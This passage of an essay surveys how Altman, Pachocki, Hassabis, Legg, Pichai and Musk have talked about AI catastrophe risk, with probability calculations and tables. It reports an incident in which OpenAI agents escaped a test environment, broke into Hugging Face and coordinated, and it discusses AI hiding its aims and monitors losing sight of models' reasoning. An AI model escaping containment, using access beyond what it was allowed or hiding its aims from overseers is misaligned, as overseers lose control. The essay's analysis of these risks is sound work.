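Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and Leike complained that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Brockman wrote in a joint reply, quoted in Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*, that there is "no proven playbook" for reaching AGI and that "empirical understanding" can help show the way. They promised to pursue the "tremendous upside" while working to reduce "serious risks", which they did not name in that passage.

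Over the following year Altman published three essays on his own blog that look very different from the two of 2015.

| | *Machine intelligence*, parts 1 and 2 (2015) | *The Intelligence Age* (September 2024) | *Reflections* (January 2025) | *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangers named** | Human extinction, most probably through a machine's indifference | Upheaval in the labour market; wars over scarce computing power | No particular disaster | Misaligned AI, vanishing jobs, power in too few hands |
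| **Space they get** | Nearly all of part 1, with remedies in part 2 | A few sentences, mostly towards the end | A short passage in a history of the company | Scattered remarks and a brief plan near the end |
| **Remedy** | Regulation, and isolated computers past a checkpoint | More chips and energy; careful navigation of the risks | Gradual release, so that society can adapt | Solve alignment, then spread access widely |
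| **Tone** | Alarmed | Exuberant | Proud and a little bruised | Calm |

None of the three later essays mentions extinction. In *The Intelligence Age* Altman conceded that the story would "not be an entirely positive" one, but his example of a downside was change in the labour market. He also thought superintelligence might be only "a few thousand days" away, whereas in 2015 he had been unsure whether it would take ten years or a hundred. He had become much more optimistic about superintelligence while expecting it sooner.

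The clearest contrast is in how Altman described the speed of AI progress. In 2015, he warned that machines that improve themselves might make progress suddenly go vertical and out of control. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he described AI that helps researchers build better AI as a "larval" form of the same process, and he was relaxed about it. He wrote that exponential progress always looks vertical from below but is "one smooth curve". If he had come to believe that, he had reason to worry less, because gradual progress gives people more time to correct mistakes.

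In the same essay, he still put solving alignment first, ahead of making superintelligence cheap and widely available. His example of a misaligned system was the social-media feed, which keeps people scrolling against their own long-term wishes. The example illustrates the problem well, but it is much milder than the comparison to bacteria on someone's hands.

Altman sounded less serene when other people raised the subject. At the New York Times DealBook Summit in December 2024, an interviewer asked whether he had faith that someone would find a way to avoid the existential threat. Windows Central's *We have this magic, Not magic* quotes him as replying that he did, that he was "a little bit too optimistic by nature", and that he assumed researchers would "figure that out". He said deep learning itself would help them. He offered no method, and because he admitted to being too optimistic,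 his confidence should be discounted somewhat.

In July 2025 Altman told the comedian Theo Von that AI was a "weird emergent thing" and that "no one knows what happens next" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity*). On 1 October 2025 the German publisher Axel Springer released an interview in which Altman declined to give its chief executive, Mathias Döpfner, a probability of catastrophe, but said that the risk was big enough to take seriously. The interview came out less than four months after *The Gentle Singularity* and two weeks after Amodei had answered a similar question with 25%.

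### The turn of 2026

In the first months of 2026, Altman gave similar warnings but paid more attention to who would control AI. In *Our principles*, published that April, Altman (2026) described widespread flourishing but warned that it was "not guaranteed", because a small group might end up holding the power. In July he proposed a US-led international forum to set safety standards, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

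Later that month, OpenAI discovered that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OKDiario's *Sam Altman, CEO de OpenAI (41 años)* (2026) reported that Altman called it the first safety incident he had felt viscerally. On a podcast at the end of July, he said that developers might have to slow down to give society time to protect itself. He also said he was terrified that people would use real fears about AI to argue that only a small group should have it.

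In early September, Altman told Axios in *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) that "we are just sailing in unknown waters" and that progress on safety would probably set the pace of development from then on. But he didn't want to "go too doomer". He thought things had gone better than people expected and that better tools were arriving along with the harder problems. He called OpenAI's leaders "pragmatic centrists", equally wary of blind optimism and doomerism.

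On 11 September, in the week of Coxon's resignation, Alyson Shontell of Fortune asked Altman about the 10% figure. According to Prothom Alo's *OpenAI's Altman won't do IPO this year, calls AI extinction risk "unacceptable"* (2026), he said that whether the chance was "10 or eight or six", developers and governments must act so that they take none of those risks, and added, "I believe we can." In *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026), he said that no gamble with humanity is acceptable and that he would stand up to his investors if he had to pause or stop development.

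None of these numbers is his own estimate. He was refusing to argue about the figure because, in his view, it makes no difference to what anyone should do. That is true for 6% and 10%, but not for one in a billion, because at that level of risk slowing the development of new medicines would probably cause more deaths than it prevented. So even someone who declines to estimate the risk has to believe it is larger than that.

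Altman told Fortune that OpenAI had not taken a 10% risk of destroying humanity and never would, according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*. He said he did not consider OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, an existential threat, but he also said "we have not solved alignment" and that no other laboratory had either. These claims are consistent if the dangerous systems still lie ahead and OpenAI will recognise them in time. The second condition is doubtful, because he said in the same interview that the Hugging Face attack had surprised him, including how the agents found each other and coordinated.

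On 12 September Altman endorsed Amodei's call to "pace the frontier". He said the change would have a downside, but one worth accepting to keep people confident that American companies were developing AI responsibly (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*, 2026). Two days later he explained on X that slowing down did not mean stopping.

### What he told the Security Council

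Altman briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September, at a meeting France convened on the safety of advanced AI. He warned of losing control of the future to AI and of AI concentrating power in too few hands. He argued that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1% (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). He said companies should not train a model unless they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control.

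The second rule is much weaker than the first. Nobody can prove that a new model carries no risk, so a literal ban on all catastrophic risk would end the development of advanced AI. A strong case still leaves some doubt. If a company is 99% sure that a model will stay under control, and losing control would be catastrophic, it is accepting a 1% risk of catastrophe, ten times the lower of the two figures Altman had just rejected. If developers did this independently for ten models, the combined risk would be about 9.6%, close to the higher figure.

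He may have meant the first statement as an aim and the second as the working rule. The Journal's *We will slow down as much as necessary* quotes another line from the speech that fits that reading. He told the council that the industry must not accept "too much technological risk" for the sake of the benefits, which implies that some risk is tolerable. (Technological risk is a broader category than catastrophe, so this doesn't strictly contradict his first statement.) He didn't say how strong the case for a model has to be, which is the practical question.

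His two dangers are also hard to avoid together, because the obvious way to control a dangerous technology is to let very few people have it, and this creates the concentration of power he fears. He told the council that safety standards should not lock in today's leading companies. On a podcast in November he described both dangers again. In one, people deliberately or accidentally hand the future to far more capable systems "and we can't get it back", and in the other, a single person, company or country becomes far too powerful, according to TechRadar's *We can't get it back*.

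### Pachocki, Brockman and a limit on intelligence

Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist in 2024, asked for "extreme caution" in his essay *An Alien Mind* of 6 September 2026. He saw signs that AI systems were already taking part in their own development and wanted voluntary slowdowns until laboratories shared safety standards, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). On 22 November he proposed that developers coordinate these slowdowns by agreeing on a level of capability and committing to "not crossing" it until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

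Pachocki's main yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gives the correct tokens the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N, and perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, Exame reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, or perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.5 if OpenAI uses natural logarithms. Pachocki thinks that new capabilities may appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2, though he doesn't know which ones. That range is an extrapolation, and he isn't proposing it as the limit.

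He wants a limit soon because he thinks AI could help find fundamental improvements in training as early as 2027, and these could outpace the methods for supervising models. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key*, noted that the proposal came while many people in the industry were alarmed by a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a report on AI speeding up AI research.

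Perplexity has gaps as a measure of danger. Further training can make a model more capable without changing its perplexity score from the first stage of training, and companies that test on different data can't compare results directly. Low perplexity also doesn't show whether a model is safe. Pachocki therefore wants to combine it with other measures. Still, two rival companies could check a perplexity score, unlike anyone's p(doom).

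Altman called Pachocki's essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. On 30 November, four years to the day after ChatGPT's release, he and Brockman took up the idea in a post, *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control (reported in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers could relax these limits as safety methods and human abilities improve, but would have to prove before each step up that their safeguards were adequate.

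They argued for the limits because even a perfectly aligned system might slip out of human control if it were far beyond human understanding, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Altman's 2015 essay warned of a machine that was dangerous because it didn't care about people, and by 2026 he also feared one that did care, if people could no longer follow or overrule its decisions. This wider class of bad outcomes needn't involve anyone dying, but a permanent loss of control would still count as an existential catastrophe under the usual definition.

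Altman and Brockman made the same case in an interview that month. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reported that both strongly disagreed with gradually handing control to AI. Altman said that he didn't want to be a Labrador, meaning a well-kept pet with no say in its own life, and that it would be "very bad" if companies treated the next four years like the last four. Researchers now monitor models partly by reading the reasoning the models write out as they work. Brockman said that this may become less effective as advanced models do more of their computation without writing it down.

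The November post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocked Altman for worrying about a pace he helps to set, and pointed out that the same post calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Altman's answer is that a careful company falls behind if it slows down alone. He admitted on X that limits were "not a natural position" for someone who loves technological acceleration.

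### Whether Altman changed his mind

Altman continued to warn about AI while running OpenAI. He was its chief executive, with the most talked-about product in the industry, when he said "lights out" and when he signed the extinction statement. He warned again in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI was larger than ever and preparing to sell shares to the public. These warnings don't fit well with what critics often say, that he moved from warning to optimism once he had a company to run, although his essays of 2015 and 2024 seem to show clearly that he did.

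Altman's writing shifted in emphasis from danger in 2015 to prosperity in 2024 and 2025. The occasions explain some of this shift. He wrote *Machine intelligence, part 1* expressly to make people afraid, and he published *The Intelligence Age* while OpenAI was raising $6.6 billion from investors. But he still acknowledged the risk of catastrophe when Döpfner asked him about it during the later period, so it is hard to argue that he had stopped believing in it.

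There is weaker evidence that Altman also changed his mind about whether people can solve the problem. In 2015 he wrote that survival "may not be possible," but nine years later he told the DealBook audience that he assumed researchers would work it out. Progress in the intervening years may have persuaded him, including models that follow instructions far better than anyone could have counted on in 2015. He may equally have felt that a chief executive can't tell a room of investors that survival may be impossible. Nothing he has published shows which explanation is correct.

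He has never stated a probability of catastrophe, so it is impossible to say whether his estimate fell. Even a large fall, say from 30% to 3%, would be compatible with what he signed in 2023 and has said since.

He still seemed confident after the Hugging Face attack that the problem can be solved. He told Fortune that no laboratory had solved alignment, but that people can keep control even as AI approaches superintelligence. The attack seems to have changed his view of the timing. In 2024 he assumed that researchers would find a solution while companies kept building, but by November 2026 he wanted the companies to agree on a point at which they would wait for a solution.

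## Google DeepMind's leaders and the risk they call non-zero

Demis Hassabis, like Altman, won't state a probability of catastrophe, but he has explained his refusal more fully. His co-founder Shane Legg gave numerical estimates in 2011, when DeepMind was about a year old. People still quote them, often with the wrong date.

### Legg's "maybe 5%, maybe 50%"

In 2011 an interviewer for LessWrong emailed AI researchers, including Legg, a list of questions about risk. One was about the probabilities of human extinction and of human suffering given "badly done AI", with no time limit.

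Legg answered that a lot depended on definitions. He thought humans would probably die out eventually and that technology would likely play a part, but he distinguished extinction within a million years from extinction within a year of something like human-level AI. For the one-year window he wrote, "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He considered prolonged suffering quite unlikely, because he thought a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would do so efficiently.

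Legg chose the one-year window himself, but it isn't clear whether he kept the interviewer's condition that developers had built the AI badly. If he did, the overall risk is lower than his numbers. Someone who thought developers had a one-in-five chance of building it badly, and that well-made AI was harmless, would have to cut his 5% and 50% to 1% and 10%. Legg mentioned only AI at roughly human level, so he had probably dropped the condition.

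Legg seems to have picked two very different numbers to show how little he knew, rather than to give a range he thought contained the right one. He was surer about how AI compared with other dangers, calling it his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen close behind.

Two sources misdate a remark that Shane Legg, Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, made in a 2011 interview. Improve the News' *Shane Legg* dates it January 2025 and attributes to him the claim that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within three years and extinction a 5–50% chance one year later. A popular online table of p(doom) figures dates it May 2025, which is when an editor retrieved the interview. Both dates make the remark look like his current view.

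The January version also combines two of Legg's answers. In 2011, he had told the same interviewer that human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. Together, the two answers imply a 2.5% to 25% chance that such an AI arrives by 2028 and humans are extinct a year later.

Legg doesn't seem to have given a public probability of extinction since. The closest is his 2023 statement to TIME that there was a 70% chance that he and others would solve the alignment problem by 2028. "I have a feeling this is doable," he said. He argued that later work had dealt with many of the difficulties that early researchers foresaw, such as getting machines to understand human values, and that many pessimists hadn't updated their views.

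The other 30% is not his p(doom), because researchers might solve the problem after 2028 but before anyone needs the solution, and a failure to solve it might not end in catastrophe. Legg also still gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. If the two forecasts were independent, they would imply a 15% chance that it arrives by then with the problem unsolved. They probably aren't independent, since faster progress leaves less time for safety work, and the 15% doesn't cover later years. But even an optimist about alignment can expect a substantial chance that human-level AI arrives before researchers know how to make it safe.

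### Why Hassabis declines to give a number

In October 2023, shortly before the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, Hassabis said the world should take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change. He argued that governments had taken too long to coordinate on the climate and must not repeat that delay with AI. Like the Statement on AI Risk, which he had signed that May, his comparison was about how much priority the risks should get and gave no probability.

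The hosts of Hard Fork, a New York Times podcast, asked Demis Hassabis for his p(doom) in February 2024. According to Mowshowitz (2024), in *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis*, he called it nonsense to put a probability on the risk. He said the disagreement between Hinton and LeCun indicated that nobody knew the answer. He was sure only that the risk was not zero and that people should research it carefully well before AGI arrived. He hoped to have a better answer in five years.

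In July 2025, the American podcaster Lex Fridman again asked Demis Hassabis for a probability of catastrophe. Hassabis replied that a number would "imply a level of precision that is not there", according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*. He called the risk "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible", which he found sobering enough. He didn't know what AI systems would be able to do, how fast they would improve, or how controllable they would be. He said some of the problems might prove easier than expected and others harder.

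Hassabis said that with so much uncertainty and such high stakes in both directions, the only rational approach was "to proceed with cautious optimism". He wanted perhaps ten times as much research into the risks. He thought that stopping people from misusing AI and keeping increasingly autonomous systems under control were equally important. DeepMind's 2025 paper on technical AGI safety concentrates on the same two problems.

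He argues that the uncertainty is too large for a percentage to be very informative, and that nobody needs one to see that the safety work is worth doing.

### How much "non-zero" leaves open

Hassabis's phrase, like Clark's "non-zero chance", fits one in a million as well as near certainty. Mowshowitz thought that Hassabis's answer might be smart public relations, given how people react to a number, but that it was the wrong way for him to think about probabilities privately. He was also disappointed that Hassabis cited the disagreement between Hinton and LeCun without saying whose arguments were better. That criticism is fair, because few people are better placed than Hassabis to judge those arguments.

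A person who is deeply uncertain can still state a probability, but new evidence may change it a lot. Suppose someone thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy, with a 2% risk of catastrophe, or hard, with a 38% risk. Their probability of catastrophe is 20%, but one good experiment might show that alignment is hard and raise it to 38%. The chance of drawing the one marked card from a shuffled pack of five is also 20%, but no amount of research will change it before someone looks at the cards.

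Hassabis is right that a bare "20%" would hide this instability and make a guess look like a measurement. But he could avoid that and still give the public more information than "non-zero" by stating a range, or by describing the easy case and the hard case separately.

Hassabis's uncertainty also rules out extreme probabilities. To justify putting the risk at one in a million, a person should be able to make a million equally confident claims and expect to be wrong about one. Nobody who finds it hugely uncertain whether advanced AI will be controllable can be that confident of safety, or nearly certain of disaster. "Probably non-negligible" also suggests that the risk is not very low, and "cautious optimism" would be an odd description of worse than even odds. A reasonable guess is that Hassabis would put the risk somewhere between 1% and 50%, not far from the two numbers Legg gave in 2011.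 This is only a guess, and Hassabis could replace it by stating his own estimate.

A non-zero risk easily justifies "the work" if he means more safety research, just as a low estimate was enough reason to sign the Statement on AI Risk. It can't justify continuing to build more capable systems, because that decision depends on how large the risk is.

A simplified calculation shows why. Let p be the probability that building advanced AI leads to catastrophe, L the loss if it does and B the benefit if it doesn't, both compared with not building it. Building is worthwhile on average only if

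(1 − p) × B > p × L, or equivalently p < B / (B + L)

If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as success would be good, proceeding is worthwhile only if the probability of catastrophe is below 10%. If it would be 99 times as bad, the limit is 1%. Hassabis's conclusion that people should proceed therefore assumes that the risk is below some limit, but he hasn't said what the limit is or why he thinks the risk is below it.

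He could reply that not building AI is also dangerous. He told Fridman that, given problems such as climate change, ageing and scarce resources, he would be "really worried for humanity" if he didn't know that something like AI was coming. Such problems increase the benefit of building AI, which is a good reason to set the limit on acceptable risk higher. (DeepMind also wouldn't stop its competitors by stopping alone.) But there is still a limit, and calling the risk "non-zero" doesn't show that it is below that limit.

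Hassabis is also more willing to put numbers on other parts of the future. In the same interview, he predicted that AI would probably have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times faster. He has some reason to treat catastrophe differently, since there is no record of it to extrapolate from, as there is for AI progress. But the effect of AGI on society seems nearly as hard to predict as its safety. On a World Economic Forum podcast, he described what happens after AGI arrives as "uncharted territory".

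Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's first chief operating officer and now its chief AI readiness officer, applies the rule more evenly. When Fortune asked her in August 2026 how likely AI is to wipe out humanity, she replied, "It's not zero," and said that anything beyond that would be guessing (Royle, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*). She was just as sceptical of Musk's prediction that money won't matter in 2036. She still thought it would be irresponsible not to talk about existential risk, and said the pandemic was a reminder that people don't always see a catastrophe coming.

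In 2023 Victoria Krakovna, a senior alignment researcher at DeepMind, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 20%. Most of the danger would probably come around the time that AI systems overtake people, so the risk is unlikely to be spread evenly over the remaining 77 years. If it were, it would come to just under 3% per decade, far below the 10% that Hubinger gives for the next ten years. Krakovna spoke for herself, as have other researchers with ties to DeepMind, including Neel Nanda, Geoffrey Irving and Alex Turner. Her figure shows that someone close to the same research thought a number could be meaningful despite the uncertainty, though it doesn't show that Hassabis privately agrees.

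The best argument for Hassabis's refusal to give a number may be what happened to Legg's answer. Fourteen years later, people were quoting Legg's two numbers as a new forecast and leaving out his "I don't know". A figure from Hassabis would reach far more people, who would probably drop its qualifications sooner. Refusing protects him and Google from that, but the public can't tell whether he thinks the risk is nearer 1% or 40%.

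### Pichai's high risk and low worry

In June 2025, Lex Fridman told Sundar Pichai, whose company owns DeepMind, that his own p(doom) was about 10% and asked for Pichai's. Pichai also gave no number. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, he says that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high" but that he is optimistic because he has faith in humanity "rising up to meet that moment".

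His reasoning draws on running a large company. He said an organisation can achieve almost anything if everyone in it works towards the same goal, but that it is very hard to organise all of humanity this way. If p(doom) were high enough, people might unite because everyone would want to prevent the disaster. He called this a "self-modulating aspect" of the risk.

Pichai's answer separates the risk before precautions, which he calls the underlying risk, from the risk that remains after them. Assuming that an adequate response removes the danger completely,

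remaining risk = underlying risk × (1 − chance of an adequate response)

Some invented numbers show how the two can come apart.

| Situation | Underlying risk | Chance of an adequate response | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A modest danger that few people take seriously | 10% | 40% | 6% |
| A grave danger that nearly everyone takes seriously | 50% | 90% | 5% |
| A grave danger that few people take seriously | 50% | 40% | 30% |

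The grave danger in the second row ends up slightly less likely to cause a catastrophe than the modest one, which is the irony Pichai had in mind. He could truthfully have said either "50%" or "5%" in that situation, and the two answers would have led to very different headlines. Pichai said he expects people to take the good path, while Amodei told CNN only that the risk depends on which path they take.

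The third row is a problem for Pichai's argument because people respond to the danger they perceive, which may be smaller than the real one. If an AI system hides its aims until it is powerful, or if the first clear warning is itself the catastrophe, people won't come together in time, even if the underlying risk is high. Warnings help only if people believe them and still have time to act, and Hassabis expects AI to change society about ten times faster than the Industrial Revolution did.

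History supports both sides. In 1987, two years after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, governments agreed to cut the chemicals responsible. But they have responded too slowly to decades of increasingly clear warnings about climate change, as Hassabis complained in 2023. AI seems more like the climate case. Ozone scientists could measure the damage directly, and industry could switch to substitutes. AI companies disagree about how to measure the danger and would have to give up enormous profits to avoid it.

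Pichai's optimism could also weaken the response he is counting on. If the head of Google says humanity will deal with the problem, listeners may reasonably conclude that someone else is already doing so. His forecast is more likely to come true if people pay attention to his warning that the underlying risk is high.

### Hassabis's proposals in 2026

In early 2026, Hassabis said in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026) that shortages of memory chips and less sharing of research were holding AI back, and that "it may be a good thing that it's not as fast". He thought there was little time left before AGI to settle questions ranging from the commercial to the philosophical. In a Stanford talk published in June, he worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories and asked for "smart regulation" that could keep up with them (Stanford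 Graduate School of Business, 2026).

TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'* reported that Hassabis saw a "precious window before AGI arrives". In July he proposed that the United States set up a standards body and that developers share new models with it 30 days before launch. If major risks came to light, the leading laboratories could coordinate a slowdown, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*.

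This plan fits his refusal to give a number, because a slowdown would depend on evidence about a particular model rather than on anyone's p(doom). He had answered similarly in February 2024, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked what would make him halt the training of Gemini 2. He suggested that one reason might be a system lying or defying instructions, and that developers should then ideally pause until they understood why. Mowshowitz found this reasonable but generic, and wanted firmer commitments.

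A trigger of this kind has an advantage over a catastrophe probability because outsiders can check whether a model deceived its testers. But someone still has to decide which risks count as major, and that decision depends partly on how likely each risk is to end in disaster. The trigger also works only for dangers that testers find. Thirty days before launch may also be too late if a system is already dangerous during training or internal use.

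On 12 September 2026 Hassabis backed Amodei's essay calling for a slower pace. He wrote that it "points towards the right path forward" and that the details needed work but "the direction is correct", in the post reproduced in NDTV's *Governments Should Listen* (2026). (NDTV still described him as DeepMind's chief executive. Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* called him its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist.)

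The endorsement seems to go further than Hassabis's July proposal, which would slow development only after someone had found a major risk. Amodei also wanted general limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Hassabis may have become more worried over the summer, or may have decided an agreement was now possible because his competitors were asking for one. His post gives no probability that would help decide between these explanations. By his own timetable, the better answer he hoped for in February 2024 is due in early 2029.

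## Elon Musk and xAI

Elon Musk gives numbers more readily than Altman or Hassabis. Since March 2024 he has usually given a probability of 10% to 20%, but the outcome he describes has varied from AI that "goes bad" to robots that kill everyone, perhaps within ten years.

| Date | Occasion | Outcome in question | Musk's answer | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Britain | AI going bad | "Not zero percent" | None |
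| March 2024 | Abundance Summit | AI ending humanity | About 10% or 20% | None |
| October 2024 | Investment conference, Riyadh | AI going bad | 10% to 20% | None |
| March 2025 | Interview with Senator Ted Cruz | Killer robots annihilating humanity | 20%, "maybe 10 percent" | Five to ten years |
| July 2025 | Launch of Grok 4 | AI being bad for humanity | No figure; most likely good | None |
| July 2026 | Interview with The Economist | Killer robots ending humanity | "Not zero" | Ten years, suggested by the interviewer |
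| September 2026 | All-In Summit, Los Angeles | Everyone dying | A joke | Ten years |

The range came from Hinton. At the Abundance Summit, Musk said there was some chance that AI would end humanity, and that he probably agreed with Hinton about how large it was. The Hans India's *Elon Musk Warns of 10-20% Chance of AI Threat to Humanity* noted that he didn't explain how he had reached the figure. Musk's number and Hinton's therefore shouldn't count as two independent estimates. Later that month, according to Benzinga (2024), Musk wrote on X that outcomes ranged from terrible to great and that great was more likely.

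In Riyadh, he gave the same range for a vaguer outcome. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) quoted him as saying that AI was "most likely going to be great", with a 10% to 20% chance "that it goes bad". Five months later, Cruz asked him how likely killer robots were to annihilate humanity. The Spectator's *Elon Musk’s AI predictions should terrify us* quotes his answer as "20 percent likely, maybe 10 percent… in five to ten years". The ellipsis makes it somewhat unclear whether the time frame applies to the percentages. If it does, this is his most alarming estimate, and it is close to Hubinger's.

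These answers are hard to reconcile. AI going bad includes robots annihilating humanity within ten years, so it should be the more likely of the two, probably by a lot. Musk could have become more worried between October and March, but "10% to 20%" is more likely his stock answer to any question about AI disaster. If so, a listener can learn from it only that he takes the risk seriously and expects a good outcome.

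A popular online table of p(doom) figures lists Musk at 10% to 30%. The article it cites has 20% in its headline, and he didn't say 30% on any of the occasions above, so the top of that range looks like a mistake. In September 2026, in the week when Hubinger's estimate was in the news, Cruz repeated on television the figure Musk had given him, according to TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026).

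### From "summoning the demon" to xAI

Musk warned about AI long before he gave a probability of catastrophe. In 2014 he compared developing AI to "summoning the demon", according to IBTimes UK's *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'*, and in 2018 he called it more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Neither comparison included a probability, nor did Altman's 2015 ranking of threats.

Between those two warnings, Musk helped found OpenAI. *Watch Elon Musk Divulge His Biggest Fear About Artificial Intelligence* (Hackett, 2016) described it as a non-profit that he backed so that AI would be developed ethically and safely. Musk later said he created it as a counterweight to Google, which then had "more or less a monopoly" on AI. MuskWiki's *AI existential risk* reports that, in a 2023 conversation with Lex Fridman, he traced his concern to a fellow founder who had called him anti-robot for being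 pro-human. He also described himself as "somewhat of a Cassandra", after the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed.

In March 2023 Musk signed the open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. By June he was saying he hadn't thought anyone would agree to it, and Fortune (2023) quoted him warning of "potentially a catastrophic outcome" if people were careless in creating AGI. He also repeated his call for strong regulation. In July he launched xAI with 11 colleagues, most of whom had worked at Google or DeepMind.

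Musk kept warning about AI after the launch. *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword* (Edgerton, 2023) reported that in September he told US senators AI could do good but could also destroy civilisation. At the British summit in November, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk Is Glad People Are 'Taking AI Seriously'*, he thought AI would most likely be a force for good, and said only that the chance of it going bad was not zero.

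### Why he builds what he fears

Musk's first reason is that other people will build AI whether or not he does. "It just seems like all roads lead to acceleration of AI," he told The Economist in July 2026, so one can "be sad about it or join the club". If abstaining wouldn't prevent anything, it would only take away his influence over how the technology turns out.

His history is the best evidence against this. In the same interview, transcribed in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he said that he had accelerated AI by creating OpenAI, from which Anthropic then split off, and that this "wasn't really my intention". He had set out to balance one company he distrusted, and his effort led to two more companies at the frontier. Anyone who believes that account needs a reason to expect a better result from founding xAI.

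Musk could plausibly argue that xAI added little speed because the race had already started by 2023, but one more company in a crowded race also has little influence over the others. Joining lowers the total risk only if xAI's good influence outweighs whatever haste it adds, and Musk hasn't shown that it does. Kyle Kosic, one of his first employees, offered a different defence when xAI launched, saying that the biggest danger was "monopolization by a couple of entities", according to Fortune (2023). More competitors make it harder for one company to control everything, but they also give each company more reason to hurry, which Amodei considers a main source of the danger.

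Musk's second reason is that he wants to build a different kind of AI. At xAI's launch he said the AI should be as curious as possible and try to understand the universe. He argued that such a system would be good for people because it would find a universe with humans more interesting than one without them. By March 2024 he was also stressing honesty as the key to safety.

The argument from honesty is the better one. A model that learns to say convenient falsehoods may also learn to hide its aims. An honest model would disclose a dangerous plan to anyone who asked, but its honesty wouldn't change its aims.

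A superintelligence could be curious about people without caring what happens to them. Biologists find fruit flies fascinating, yet they breed, dissect and discard them in enormous numbers. A superintelligence that was merely curious about people might keep a few thousand of them for study, or lose interest once it had learned what it wanted to know. Seeking the truth about what people want doesn't lead to giving it to them either, since a successful con artist understands his victims very well and uses that understanding to cheat them.

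Even if Musk is right that a truth-seeking superintelligence would value humanity, this would support a lower probability of catastrophe for xAI's systems than for its rivals' only if xAI could reliably produce such a system and its rivals could not, or would not. There is little sign that either condition holds. Other developers also train their models to be accurate. Altman said in September 2026 that no laboratory had solved alignment, and xAI has published nothing that obviously makes it an exception.

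In July 2025, the day before Musk presented Grok 4, Grok posted attacks on Jews on X and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI staff had to remove the posts. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, judged that Musk had put speed ahead of safety to catch up with OpenAI. The episode shows that a company can say it is building a truth-seeking AI and release something else. It doesn't prove that xAI is the most dangerous of the three companies, because models from Anthropic and OpenAI have also failed in alarming ways.

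Musk's 10% to 20% estimate covers AI in general, and he first gave it after xAI was running. He has not publicly claimed a lower figure for his own company. Even if xAI were perfectly safe, everyone would still face the risk from other developers. Amodei's airline comparison obscures the same problem.

### "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen"

At the Grok 4 launch, Musk asked whether an intelligence far greater than our own would be bad or good for humanity, and said he thought it would most likely be good. He said he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the thought that, even if it wasn't, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". He also called the speed of AI progress "in some ways a little terrifying".

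Musk was expressing a preference about when to live, which plenty of people with no power over AI might share. People quote the line as proof of recklessness, but he gave no odds in it. It is uncomfortable because he said it while presenting a product meant to bring that future closer.

A year later, Zanny Minton Beddoes, The Economist's editor-in-chief, asked Musk whether he had changed his view that there was a 10% to 20% chance of killer robots wiping out humanity. He said that the risk was "not zero" and that he had decided "to look on the bright side" because he saw no way to stop AI. Asked whether he still held to the figure, he replied that in the long run everyone is dead, talked about the heat death of the universe, and said, "Let's enjoy the ride."

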